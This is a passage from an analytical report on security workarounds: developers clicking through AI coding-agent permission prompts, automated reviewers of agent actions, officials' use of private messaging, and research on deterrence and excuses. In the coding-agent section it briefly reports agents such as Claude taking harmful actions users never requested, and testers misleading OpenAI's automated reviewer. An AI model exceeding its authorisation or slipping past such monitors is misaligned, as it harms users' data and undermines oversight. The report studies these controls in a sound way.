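The evidence that this design reduces workarounds is mostly indirect. Employees at the second company in Kirlappos's thesis said that getting access quickly reduced their need to share passwords. Hassidim and colleagues didn't test their proposal. A technology company's account of its own system can show that the design is workable, but not how many passwords its engineers would have shared without it. An employer could test the design by introducing it in some teams before others, then comparing how long failures lasted, how many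 people shared credentials and how many emergency logins went unreviewed.

### AI coding assistants that ask permission

An AI coding agent can run commands and change files on the developer's computer. It prompts the developer for approval before many of these actions. This prompt is a security control, because a careless command can delete data or expose a password. A developer who clicks "approve" without reading defeats the control, even if her employer has no rule about it.

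Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93 percent of prompts. Anthropic blames approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Its later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97 percent. But when Claude presented whole plans for approval, users rejected 39 percent of them.

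A high approval rate doesn't prove that anyone was careless. If 97 percent of commands are safe, someone who reads every one will approve about 97 percent. The rejected plans don't prove vigilance either, because a developer may reject a safe plan that she doesn't like. Measuring attention requires showing people a dangerous command and seeing whether they stop it.

Anthropic tested whether people would reject dangerous commands, using 1,053 paid testers in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) rejected it. Anthropic also gave the commands to auto mode, an automatic check in which a second AI system decides whether an action may go ahead.

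| | Tester rejected the command | Tester approved the command |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 |

Auto mode blocked 89 percent of the commands. The testers caught six of the 116 it missed, so a person clicking through prompts this way would have added little as a second check.

The testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. A compliance budget that runs down with use would produce this pattern. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start. Testers missed about 83 percent of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so tiredness within a session can't explain most of the misses, although the testers may already have had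 a habit of clicking through prompts.

Developers at work may well do better than the testers did, because the testers had no data of their own to lose and some may have assumed, correctly, that nothing bad could happen. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, which it published to explain why it was making auto mode the default.

### What developers say about approving

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permission, just under half said they read permission requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them and a fifth said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that reading every request defeated the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click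 something". Another said there were too many to go through.

These developers still cared about the risk. About three quarters said they looked harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 62 percent said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. Some interviewees paid less attention when the agent was working in an isolated environment where it could do little damage, which is reasonable if the isolation works. Checking some requests more closely than others makes sense, but it depends on noticing the one unusual request among many ordinary ones, which Anthropic's testers seldom did.

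Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents. Sixty-four percent often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21 percent for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36 percent for connecting to the internet or outside services.

Developers who closely reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote were not much more careful about approval prompts. Among them, 61 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of other developers, a difference that could easily be chance. Checking code is an established part of a programmer's job, and colleagues will see the result. A command may leave no trace in the finished code, so a programmer could approve one that deletes the wrong file or exposes a password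 and still deliver good work.

Developers who knew about the danger tended to be less careful. Of those aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who weren't. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users could have both heard of more incidents and approved more requests. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone, also reported approving without close review more often than other developers for six of the seven types.

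Developers who follow security news may be more honest about their habits, and some may have learned of the risk through their own mistakes, so the results do not show that learning about incidents makes people careless. The researchers also kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing incomplete, duplicate, suspiciously quick and apparently automated ones, so the sample is far from random. Still, the results do not support the idea that warning developers about incidents would be enough to make them read the prompts.

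Experience may change how developers supervise an agent as well as how much. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code run without individual approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users did so more often. Wu and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. A developer who watches the work and stops it when it goes wrong may be supervising better than one who approves each step without reading, but interrupting the agent can't undo a deletion that has already happened.

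### Fewer prompts

The companies that make these tools have responded mainly by reducing the number of permission prompts. One method is a sandbox, which restricts an agent to certain folders and websites and lets it work there without asking for approval. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut prompts by 84 percent in the company's internal use.

OpenAI added an automatic reviewer to its coding agent, Codex, for actions that cross the boundary. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that sessions stopped for human approval about 200 times less often than when a person approved each such action. In their illustration from the company's own use, an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 720 would previously have interrupted someone. The reviewer approves 713 and rejects seven. The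 agent finds a safer alternative for four of those seven, and a person must handle the other three.

At ten seconds each, 720 prompts would take a developer two hours, while three prompts would take 15 minutes even at five minutes each. So the reduction leaves developers time for careful review, but the count doesn't show that they use it that way. A better test would be to plant dangerous commands among the few remaining prompts and compare the share people catch with the 13.6 percent in Anthropic's experiment.

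Fewer prompts may also keep people from abandoning the control. Trębacz and colleagues write that frustrated users switched to a mode with no enforced limits or approved whole classes of commands in advance. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with the permission checks off. These users had almost no review in place, so even an imperfect automatic check is likely to be an improvement.

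Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode could be a step backwards for a developer who reads every prompt. When the company tested an early version on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the check missed 17 percent, or about nine. In those cases it usually detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. OpenAI's testers also found ways to mislead its automated reviewer into approving commands.

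Anthropic also offers some evidence from ordinary use. Among sessions flagged by its safety systems, an AI model judged that 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who approved by hand may have had riskier tasks. Randomly assigning users to the two modes would give a fairer comparison.

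OpenAI says in *Running Codex safely* that everyday low-risk actions should go ahead without friction and riskier ones should stop for review. This resembles the arrangement for live systems, which allows freedom within narrow limits and requires a second opinion beyond them. When Wu and colleagues surveyed developers about what would persuade them to give agents more freedom, more than half of those who answered wanted limits on what the agent could do, a clear view of its actions or a way to undo them.

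An undo button would help even a developer who hadn't read the approval prompt. It can't retrieve a password that the agent has already sent to someone else, so such actions still need a check beforehand. Anthropic recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, even with auto mode on. A developer who follows that advice may have to read one command carefully after weeks of letting the software approve everything.

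## Officials and bankers on unapproved messaging apps

People who turn to shadow IT replace the software their employer chose, whereas a developer who approves commands without reading them is still using it. Private email and messaging apps are easy replacements because most people, and the people they want to reach, already have them on their phones. In government and banking, the rules against using them protect the record of decisions as well as their secrecy.

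### Hidden tools and open ones

*Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT* (Klotz, Kopper and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 107 studies published between 2000 and 2018. The table lists the causes, benefits and risks that came up most often, with the share of studies that discussed each.

| Causes | Benefits | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| Official systems fall short (41%) | Higher productivity (33%) | Weak security and privacy (33%) |
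| IT department out of step with the rest of the business (41%) | Innovation (25%) | Poor links to official systems, inconsistent data (28%) |
| Motivated employees and colleagues' example (30%) | Flexibility (16%) | Duplicated effort (26%) |

The percentages show what researchers wrote about, which may not be what happens most often at work. Estimates of shadow IT use also vary widely. Klotz and colleagues cite a finding that 80 percent of employees use software their IT department hasn't approved, while *Shadow IT Transformation in the Post Pandemic Digital Workplace*, a 2025 review of 67 studies, puts adoption at 41 percent in 2022. The two figures may well be measures of different things.

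Klotz and colleagues also cite a study whose researchers doubted that improving an official system would win back people who used unapproved ones. Those people found the official system just as useful as everyone else did. The doubt is plausible for messaging, because someone can have no complaint about the office email and still prefer WhatsApp if colleagues reply faster there.

Klotz and colleagues use the term "shadow IT" only for tools that a department hides from the IT staff, and call tools that a department runs openly "business-managed IT". One of their examples is a web platform that employees built for sales representatives and engineers, with functions for construction drawings, order scheduling and price calculations. While such a platform stays hidden, nobody outside the team checks its security, and it may stop working when the person who built it leaves. Once the IT staff know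 about it, the company can close it, take it over or share the work, for example with the IT department managing the risks and the sales team deciding what the platform should do. They think a complete ban on unapproved tools is usually unreasonable, but accept that critical processes and highly regulated businesses may need one.

Some users of shadow IT don't know that they are breaking a rule, as was true of 80 percent of the employees who violated IT standards in another study cited in the review. Others know the rule but excuse themselves with what researchers call a neutralization, a justification that lets a person break a rule without feeling guilty. Haag and Eckhardt (2015), in *Justifying Shadow IT Usage*, proposed a laboratory experiment on three of these justifications: that the tool was necessary, that it hurt nobody, and that the restriction was unjust. They expected these excuses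 to matter less where guidelines explicitly banned the tool.

Haag, Eckhardt and Schwarz (2019), in *The Acceptance of Justifications among Shadow IT Users and Nonusers*, found that whether users accepted justifications for using shadow IT depended on whether they thought others were breaking the rules too. Nonusers accepted a colleague's justification if they expected the tool to bring benefits. An official who never uses WhatsApp for work may say nothing about a minister who does, as long as the minister gets things done.

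### Private email at the State Department

The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Office of the Secretary* (2016) covers the email habits of five US secretaries of state and their staff from 1997 onwards. For most of that time, staff had to preserve any email that documented official business, usually by printing and filing it. From 2005, they also had to do their normal daily work on systems the department had authorised. Neither rule banned personal email outright. In 2015 the department discouraged it except in "very limited circumstances", without explaining what those were.

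The limits of approved systems led some officials to use other tools. When Colin Powell became secretary of state in 2001, the State Department's email reached only other department staff. He had a private line installed in his office and used his own account on a laptop to write to people outside. His chief information officer knew about this, and Powell wanted every employee to have similar access. The department introduced internet access and outside email during his tenure, but he kept using his personal account.

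In 2011 a former director of policy planning told Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, that the State Department's technology was so antiquated that "NO ONE uses a State-issued laptop", and that even high officials used home email to get their work done quickly. That was probably an exaggeration, but the complaint had some basis. Of 30 staff who answered a questionnaire under Clinton's successor, John Kerry, 11 had used personal accounts or devices for official business, usually because their connection failed while they were travelling.

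The department usually refused employees' requests to use outside services for file sharing or video calls. A senior IT official told the inspector general that it seldom saw a case of absolute necessity. The department had good reasons for caution, since attackers were targeting officials' private accounts by 2011. But an employee who can't use a file-sharing service may email the file from home instead, which exposes it to the same attackers.

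Clinton used a personal account on a private server throughout her four years in office. The inspector general found no evidence that she had asked for approval, and the officials responsible said they would have refused. She also broke records rules by leaving office without handing over her work emails. In December 2014 she supplied about 30,000 of them at the department's request. Powell broke the same rule and had supplied none by May 2016. The inspector general noted that policy was much less settled in Powell's time than in Clinton's.

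Representatives of both secretaries argued that the department already had copies of the messages, because the secretaries had written to colleagues at their government addresses. The inspector general did not accept this as a way of preserving records. Relying on recipients' copies leaves out everything sent to people outside the department, and anyone looking for a message has to guess who received it.

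The inspector general also identified more than 90 employees who sometimes used personal email accounts for official business under Powell and his successor, Condoleezza Rice. Four of Clinton's immediate staff used personal accounts extensively, and one of them averaged nine work emails a day.

The department enforced its rules least strictly on its most senior officials. Departing employees have to sign a statement that they have surrendered all official documents, but the department did not ask secretaries of state to sign it. In late 2010, two members of the technical staff separately raised concerns about Clinton's account with their director. One said the director told staff never to speak of the system again. The other said the director claimed that the department's lawyers had approved it, but the inspector general found no evidence that they had.

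The department treated Scott Gration, who became ambassador to Kenya in 2011, differently. He issued a policy that allowed him and his staff to use commercial email for daily business. Security officials wrote to him and sent an expert to advise the embassy, then told him in July 2011 that the rules did not permit this, but he continued. The department began disciplinary proceedings over this and several other matters, and he resigned before it imposed a penalty. The inspector general found no other senior official who had faced such proceedings for relying on outside systems.

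The department agreed with all eight of the inspector general's recommendations, which included more frequent reminders, examples of when personal email was acceptable, exit statements for secretaries and penalties for breaking the rules. None called for better laptops or remote connections. The department also considered regular audits of personal email use but decided they would not be feasible, so it had no obvious way to learn whether the reminders and penalties changed anything.

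A review in *The American Archivist*, also titled *Office of the Secretary* (2017), concluded that the findings reflect worse on archival practice than on the department's senior management. This view has some merit, because a secretary who moved to a government account would still have had to print and file her emails, and 30,000 over four years is about 30 each working day. Her staff could have done the printing, but a system that saved messages automatically would have made it unnecessary.

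### WhatsApp in the British health department

Ministers and staff at the UK Department of Health and Social Care used private accounts throughout the Covid-19 pandemic. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces British law on data protection and freedom of information, investigated after complaints from a campaign group for bereaved families, among others. The ICO's *Behind the screens* (2022) lists 29 private WhatsApp accounts, 17 text-message accounts, eight email accounts and one LinkedIn account used to share official information.

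It is harder to say who broke a rule, because the department's policies did not cover everyone. They prohibited employees from using private accounts for work except in exceptional circumstances, which the pandemic clearly was, but did not apply to ministers or the non-executive directors on the department's board. Cabinet Office guidance from 2013 applied to ministers and allowed other forms of electronic communication if they copied substantive discussions to a government system. Using a private account was also legal. The ICO called the policies inconsistent, unclear and out of date, and mostly blamed the department.

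The approved alternative was an official account, which every minister and director had or could have had. Ministers told the ICO that this did not suit the way they worked, because they found it easier to handle their ministerial, parliamentary and party duties through one account. Lord Bethell, a health minister, described answering urgent emails about several of his roles on one device while sitting in the House of Lords.

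That explains why a minister might use one phone, but the department could have let ministers open their official account on it. Some officials also made the habit worse by sending formal advice directly to ministers' private accounts, and the department's most senior people received emails with those private addresses copied in. The official in charge of information risk knew about the practice, but the data protection officer did not. No one assessed the risks, and the practice continued for more than a year.

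The ICO reprimanded the department but did not fine it. It recommended consistent guidance, a register of people with permission to use private channels, and a procedure for moving their messages to official systems. It also asked the department to contact former ministers and senior staff about messages they might still hold. These measures would bring hidden tools closer to business-managed IT. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, similarly argued in *Information Commissioner's report shows government has yet to fix its WhatsApp problem* that WhatsApp is not going away, "and nor should it". However, a minister who wanted to keep a conversation quiet could stay off the register, or register one account and use another.

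### Signal at the Pentagon

On 15 March 2025, a few hours before American aircraft attacked Houthi forces in Yemen, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent details of the attack to a group chat on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The group included a reporter. According to findings quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Inside the Pentagon IG's Findings on Signalgate*, the details included the number of manned aircraft and the times of their strikes.

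The Defense Department's inspector general investigated Hegseth at the request of the Senate Armed Services Committee. Department staff may not use a personal device for official business or send nonpublic information through an unapproved commercial messaging app. The inspector general concluded that Hegseth did not comply with this rule (Defense One, 2025). His spokesman called the report a "TOTAL exoneration".

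In *Evaluation of the Secretary of Defense's Reported Use of a Commercially Available Messaging Application* (2025), the inspector general found that some of what Hegseth sent matched an email he had received the day before from the commander of US forces in the region. The commander had classified the email as secret and not for release to foreigners. So an approved channel existed for sending Hegseth this information, though it might not have reached everyone in the group as quickly. Encryption didn't prevent the main failure, because Signal protects messages on their way to group members and the reporter was one of them.

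News From The States reports that eight officials told investigators about several Signal groups in which Hegseth and others allegedly discussed official business. One official said Hegseth had posted the same attack plans in a second group, called "Defense Team Huddle". Hegseth declined to give any information about that group.

The inspector general made no recommendation about Signal in this evaluation, reasoning that commercial messaging apps created records problems across the department. A companion report from the same day covers the wider issue and, according to DefenseScoop, summarises the inspector general's earlier projects. Shadow IT research supports a department-wide approach, since people who see others ignoring a rule find it easier to excuse doing the same. But a reminder to all staff would have little effect if they had seen the head of the department break the rule without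 consequence.

### Fines on Wall Street

US banks and brokers have to keep records of their staff's business messages so that regulators can check them. Since 2021 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has fined firms whose staff discussed business on channels the firms don't record. The State Department, by comparison, took action against one ambassador. If punishment reduces the use of unapproved apps, the effect should be easiest to find at banks and brokers.

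The fines can't show whether the use of unapproved apps fell, because they reflect how hard the regulator is working and concern messages that staff have already sent. A firm's own count of violations is not much better, because a firm that has paid a fine will probably look harder for violations.

Suppose 400 of a bank's 1,000 traders use private apps for business and the bank catches one in ten, which gives 40 cases a year. After a fine, it buys monitoring software that catches half of them. If the number of traders using private apps then falls to 200, the bank records 100 cases, a rise of 150 percent even though the number of offenders has halved. Recorded cases could also fall without any change in behaviour if traders moved their conversations to second phones that the software couldn't see. A large order for monitoring software is therefore evidence that a firm fears another fine,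 but it reveals very little about what its traders are doing.

Recipients' records would give a better measure of how often bankers use private accounts. The emails Clinton handed over did not include 19 that she had exchanged with General David Petraeus. They came to light because he had used his official account and the Defense Department had kept them. Some of a bank's clients also keep their messages. A regulator could sample those messages from before and after a fine and count how many came from bankers' private accounts, without relying on the bankers' honesty or the bank's software. Anonymous surveys could help too, particularly if they asked bankers about their colleagues, as Hassidim et al. did in studying hospital passwords.

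Comparing firms that were fined with firms that weren't would be an imperfect test of whether the fines worked, because every bank learns of the fines and those that weren't fined may tighten their rules too. If messages on private apps fell equally in both groups, the fines might have had no effect, or they might have deterred the whole industry.

Also, the firm pays the fine, while the trader bears the burden of complying. A client who writes to her on WhatsApp expects an answer there, and she may lose business if she asks the client to switch to a recorded app. A fine affects her only if the firm responds to it, such as by cutting the pay of people who break the rule or giving traders a recorded app that clients are willing to use.

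Supervisors strongly influence which of these happens. If a trader's supervisor gives instructions on WhatsApp, the trader can't easily refuse to read them, and the supervisor won't want to report a conversation she started. Junior staff at the British health department were in a similar position when private addresses appeared on emails to its most senior officials. A regulator that wanted to know whether fines were working could start by checking supervisors' phones, since a team is unlikely to give up an app its supervisor still uses.

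### Convenience or evasion

*Normalizing the Shadows* (Haag and Eckhardt, 2014) defines shadow IT use as a response to constraints at work by people who want to do their jobs better and don't mean to harm the organisation. That definition fits an official who uses her own email because the government laptop won't connect, but not one who chooses an app so that nobody can later find out what she said. A better laptop would probably satisfy the first official, but the second wouldn't use it when she had something to hide. Both may use the same app, and one person may have both motives.

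Copying messages to an official system suggests that an official used a private account for convenience, because someone who wanted to avoid a record would have no reason to create one. The ICO found that the health ministers it investigated regularly copied their messages this way. But much of its evidence came from the department's own systems, which would not contain messages that nobody had copied. A minister could also forward the routine messages and keep back the embarrassing ones. An investigator with access to the whole private account could compare the messages that were copied with those that were not. Forgetfulness would be a good explanation if the missing messages were mostly about meeting times, but a poor one if they were mostly about disputed contracts.

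How people respond when offered a working alternative is also informative. In January 2009, State Department officials discussed giving Clinton a separate computer so that she could check her email at her desk. A senior official called this the best solution, but nobody set it up. The department also tried to supply her with a secure smartphone and failed. So far, Clinton seems to have wanted a tool that worked.

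The later evidence is more ambiguous. In November 2010, when Clinton's emails were not reaching staff, an aide suggested a government address. Clinton replied that they should get a separate address or device, but that she didn't want "any risk of the personal being accessible". In August 2011 officials proposed a government BlackBerry and pointed out that its email would be subject to freedom of information requests. The aide rejected the idea of two devices. The inspector general found no evidence that Clinton got a government address or device afterwards.

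It is normal to want family messages kept private, and carrying two phones is a nuisance. But a separate government account would have protected Clinton's family messages, and the officials had mentioned public access to her email when they offered it. Her refusal is consistent with wanting to avoid either the inconvenience or the public access. Refusing a single phone with both accounts would have been hard to explain by inconvenience, but the department did not offer one. Clinton and Hegseth both declined to be interviewed for their respective evaluations, so neither inspector general could question them about their reasons.

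Deleting messages is stronger evidence of evasion than failing to save them, especially if the user knows that someone has asked for them. An automatic deletion setting is weaker evidence than deleting by hand, since it also limits the damage if someone steals the phone. Investigators can check when the user turned the setting on. Turning it on the week an inquiry began is more suspicious than turning it on the day she installed the app, which may just be caution.

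The timing of a switch within a conversation can also help explain it. If a banker discusses prices on the recorded system and then writes "call me on WhatsApp" when the subject turns to a client's plans, the recorded system was evidently working a minute earlier. Monitoring software can search for phrases like this, but it will miss people who agree to switch in person.

An employer could identify many of the people who use unapproved apps only for convenience by providing a recorded version of the app they already use, on the phone they already carry. Those people should switch within a few weeks. Some of the others will be slow to change or have clients who refuse to switch, so the employer should ask them why they haven't switched before it accuses anyone.

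## What predicts circumvention

Case studies can explain why a particular nurse copied a wristband or a minister used WhatsApp, but not which reasons matter most across a workforce. Researchers usually try to find that out with questionnaires. Employees rate how far they agree with statements about their work, their colleagues and the chance of punishment, then say whether they follow the security rules or intend to. For example, someone who agrees that her employer monitors computer use properly gets a high score for expecting to be caught.

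The researchers then calculate correlations, which are numbers between −1 and 1 that describe how closely two scores rise and fall together. Suppose 200 employees fill in a questionnaire, and 100 of them rate their chance of being caught higher than the other 100 do. If expecting to be caught is unrelated to compliance, about 50 of those 100 will also be in the more compliant half. With a correlation of .33, about 61 will be, with .66 about 73, and with 1 all 100. (The figures 61 and 73 assume that the scores follow a bell curve.) A negative correlation means that one score tends to fall as the other rises.

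Even a high correlation between breaking security rules and expecting not to be caught would not show which causes the other. An employee who has shared her login for years without trouble will have learned that nobody checks, so her low expectation of being caught would be a result of breaking the rule rather than the cause.

### Expected punishment

Deterrence theory, which security researchers borrowed from criminology, assumes that people compare what they would gain from breaking a rule with what they would risk. The risk depends on how likely, severe and swift the punishment would be. Suppose an employee could avoid a 20-minute wait for the help desk by using a colleague's login, and would give up ten hours of her time to avoid a reprimand. If the chance of a reprimand is 1 in 100, her expected loss is six minutes, so she borrows the login. She would wait only if the chance were above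 1 in 30.

*A Meta-Analysis of Deterrence Theory in Information Security Policy Compliance Research* (Trang and Brendel, 2019) combined the results of 35 studies with 10,547 responses. After correction for imprecise questionnaires, the average correlation with compliance was .33 for the likelihood of formal punishment and .29 for its severity. The correlation was weaker for the speed of punishment (.22), though only four studies had measured it. Trang and Brendel call these effects small to medium.

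The correlations behind these averages vary widely. Trang and Brendel estimate that the correlation for severity would lie between .04 and .54 in 80 percent of settings, which ranges from almost no link to a fairly strong one. Chance and imprecise measurement explained only about a tenth of the variation among the studies, so most of it must come from differences in the respondents or in the questions they were asked.

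Trang and Brendel expected punishment to matter less when a violation wasn't malicious, because people with no bad motive may not weigh costs and benefits before they act.

| Type of violation | Correlation with severity of punishment | Correlation with likelihood of punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Not malicious | .24 | .36 |
| Malicious or partly malicious | .40 | .30 |

Only the difference in severity was statistically significant. That difference suggests that harsher penalties are least effective at deterring the behaviour most like a workaround, such as leaving a computer logged in. Employers may deter this behaviour more effectively by noticing more cases and responding mildly than by threatening dismissal. But the two categories don't match the definition of a workaround very well. Trang and Brendel found only one study of clearly malicious behaviour, so they combined it with studies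 of "partially malicious" behaviour, including unauthorised access. An employee who uses a colleague's login to finish a quotation could fall into either group.

The wording of the questions also mattered. The likelihood of punishment correlated with behaviour at .41 in studies that asked about following rules, but at only .27 in studies that asked about breaking them. Trang and Brendel had predicted the opposite. They suggest that people avoid risk when they think of compliance as a gain. A more mundane explanation is that some people agree with almost any statement. Someone who agrees both that her employer monitors staff and that she intends to comply will raise the correlation, whether or not the monitoring affects her. If the questionnaire asks instead whether she intends to break the rules, the same habit will lower it.

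Punishment appeared to matter more in countries where people readily accept that power is unequal, such as China and South Korea. The likelihood of punishment correlated with compliance at .56 in those countries, compared with .29 in countries such as the United States and Finland. Trang and Brendel sorted the studies by each country's average attitude to unequal power. Vance, Siponen and Straub (2020), in *Effects of Sanctions, Moral Beliefs, and Neutralization on Information Security Policy Violations*, object that a national average is a poor guide to an individual employee's attitude, and recommend measuring each person's cultural values. They also cite a literature review by Cram and colleagues, which found that detection and other people's expectations played different roles in the Asia-Pacific region than in Europe and North America. The regional difference may well be real, but something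 other than attitudes to authority could cause it, such as how companies there supervise their staff.

These figures don't show what would happen if an employer announced a harsher penalty. Trang and Brendel used only correlations and deliberately excluded the effects of experiments that varied the punishment. Companies that monitor their staff well may also have clearer rules and better IT support, either of which could explain why their employees comply. Siponen, Soliman and Vance (2021) want researchers to examine the basic assumptions of deterrence theory directly. One assumption to examine is that the employee with the quotation thinks about punishment at all before she turns to her colleague's screen.

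### Justifications

Neutralizations, or justifications for breaking a rule, predict the intention to break it better than punishment does. The criminologists Sykes and Matza described five of them in 1957, including the claims that nobody was hurt and that loyalty to others came first. In *Neutralization*, Siponen and Vance (2010) brought the idea into research on security rules and measured six justifications.

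Participants read a short story about an employee who broke a rule, then estimated how likely they would be to do the same. In one story, Hannu is away on a business trip when a co-worker needs a file from his computer. Company policy forbids sharing passwords, but he shares his because he expects this to save the company a lot of time. Participants also rated general statements about when it is acceptable to break security policy.

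| Justification | Example of a statement | Correlation with intention |
|---|---|---|
| Higher loyalties | Breaking the policy is all right if it gets a job done | .66 |
| Necessity | It is all right under a tight deadline | .57 |
| The ledger | My hard work makes up for an occasional violation | .55 |
| No injury | It is all right if no harm is done | .53 |
| Condemning the rule-makers | It is less wrong if the policy takes too much time to follow | .45 |
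| No responsibility | It is all right if you aren't sure what the policy is | .34 |

Expected formal punishment correlated at only −.28 with the same intentions, close to the average that Trang and Brendel found. The correlations were similar for the expected loss of colleagues' or managers' respect (−.30) and for shame (−.26).

The .66 correlation is high, but the two questions behind it are very similar. Hannu broke a rule to get a job done, so people who think that is all right will naturally say they might do the same. The correlation may partly reflect people giving the same opinion twice. They also answered both questions in the same questionnaire, which can inflate a correlation. Siponen and Vance mixed up the order of the questions to reduce this problem, and two statistical checks showed no sign that it was serious.

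A justification can also be true, since deadlines are sometimes tight and some policies do take too long to follow. An employee who agrees with the statement about time may be making an excuse, or she may be reporting a burden that her employer could reduce, but her score is the same either way. So the research on justifications doesn't really compete with the idea that burdensome rules lead to workarounds, because it partly measures burden.

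Hannu's employer could test his excuse for sharing his password by putting the files his team needs in a shared folder. If he then stopped sharing it, the excuse was probably accurate. If he carried on, the employer would have more reason to challenge his belief that sharing is harmless. Asking people afterwards why they broke a rule is less useful, because they can think of a justification after breaking it as easily as before.

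Excuses presumably matter only to people who would otherwise think it wrong to break the rule. Vance and colleagues argue that a strong moral belief can override self-interest, so that someone won't do what she considers wrong even if she is certain to get away with it. A good excuse would let her do it without giving up the belief. By contrast, the staff who left the gate open at a Russian nuclear site seem to have seen nothing wrong with it, so they needed no excuse and arguing against excuses would have achieved nothing.

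### Colleagues and managers

People may care more about what their colleagues think than about the disciplinary code. *Validating a Control-Based Model of Information Security Policy Compliance*, another meta-analysis, found that informal social controls and self-control did more to promote compliance than formal controls such as monitoring, rewards and deterrence. An example of social control is the teammate at the energy company who turned the display upside down on unlocked computers. Trang and Brendel found no meaningful difference between formal punishments and informal ones, such as losing a manager's respect. However, they had only four studies of informal punishment, with 976 responses, and social control can include more than punishment.

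Questionnaires often assume that colleagues and managers disapprove of violations. Siponen and Vance asked how likely participants were to lose their manager's good opinion if they broke security policy. But in one of their scenarios, a manager tells an employee, Seija, to leave her account logged in so that other employees can use it, although company policy firmly forbids it. Her manager would think less of her if she logged out. A low score could therefore mean that an employee doesn't care about her manager's opinion, or that she cares a great deal and her manager wants the rule broken.

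Closer supervision might work for the first employee, but it would make things worse with Seija if it came from the same manager. A researcher could tell the two employees apart by also asking whether the manager follows the rule. Many of the recruits at the energy company, who used other people's logins with their managers' approval, would probably have answered as Seija did.

### Stress and bad days

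Ophoff and Renaud (2021), in *Revealing the Cyber Security Non-Compliance “Attribution Gulf”*, collected 26 explanations for rule-breaking from the research literature. They list stress, frustration, overwork and justification separately, but these can also be steps in one process:

1. A security rule places a burden on an employee. For example, the system rejects her new password four times.
2. She becomes frustrated, and feels that the security department doesn't care whether she can work.
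3. Her frustration makes a justification easier to accept. She decides that people who write such rules can't expect her to follow them.
4. She breaks a rule that she would normally have followed.

This account and the compliance budget make different predictions about easy rules. If the employee has run out of patience for extra effort, she will skip the next step that takes time, such as encrypting a file. If she is angry and feels that she no longer owes the security department anything, she may also break rules that take almost no effort to follow, such as the one against leaving confidential papers on her desk. In that case, fixing the password system would not only save time but also improve compliance with unrelated rules.

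A one-time questionnaire can't test this sequence well because it compares different people. In a hypothetical example, Anna handles medical records and meets ten security prompts on an ordinary day, while Ben works in marketing and meets two. Anna is careful by temperament and breaks a rule on 5 percent of ordinary days, compared with 20 percent for Ben. A survey of people like them would suggest that security prompts make employees more obedient. But when the number of prompts doubles, Anna breaks a rule on 15 percent of days and Ben on 30 percent. A researcher would have to follow each of them from day to day to see that a heavier burden leads both to break rules more often.

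Diary studies can test whether stress leads employees to break security rules. Participants answer a few short questions at the end of each working day about the obstacles they met, how they felt and whether they broke a rule. The researcher compares each participant's bad days with the same person's good days, which holds temperament, job and employer's policies constant. If stress does lead to violations, a participant's frustration should rise on days with more obstacles, and violations should follow on the same day or the next.

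Some doubt would remain even then. A Thursday deadline could make Anna notice every prompt and also give her a reason to ignore the rules, so reported prompts and violations would rise together even if the prompts didn't cause the violations. Asking about deadlines in the diary would help. People may also behave better when they know they will have to report on themselves in the evening, or forget to fill in the diary on the worst days, which matter most.

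The diaries that NIST employees kept in 2014 cover only the first half of the sequence, because they did not record rule-breaking. Frustration could explain why the Dutch nurses used more workarounds in the evening, but so could an exhausted compliance budget or a heavier workload.

### Intentions and actions

People may not do what they say they would. Employees at the energy company, for example, seemed more willing to confront strangers without visitor badges when answering a survey than when interviewed. People filling in a questionnaire don't face the pressures they would at work, such as a colleague waiting for a file or a stranger at the barrier holding a heavy box.

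Trang and Brendel compared studies that used invented stories with studies of people's own behaviour at work. They found no significant difference in the correlations and concluded that both designs seem equally well suited. This is reassuring about the use of stories, but it does not show that either design measures what employees actually do. Their example of a question about someone's own behaviour is whether the person might avoid misusing the internet in future, which is also a question about intentions. They note that researchers usually measure actual behaviour through self-reports. If employees make themselves look good in both kinds of study, the results could be similar but wrong.

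Intentions also don't account for opportunity. In a hypothetical group of 100 employees, 30 say they would share a password and 70 say they wouldn't. Over the next year, colleagues ask ten of the 30, who all agree, and 20 of the 70, half of whom do. Of the 20 people who share a password, half had said they wouldn't. In this example, being asked predicts sharing better than intention does, since 20 of the 30 people who are asked share a password, compared with ten of the 30 who had said they would. Whether anyone asks depends mainly on how many colleagues are waiting for access, which a questionnaire about attitudes doesn't measure.

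Some studies, such as those of Dutch nurses and Anthropic's testers, recorded what people did, along with circumstances such as the time of day or the number of prompts a person had already seen. Only the surveys measured beliefs about punishment or the acceptability of excuses, and they did not observe behaviour. So it is hard to say whether a nurse who accepts excuses skips more scans than a colleague who doesn't, or whether both skip scans when the ward is busy.
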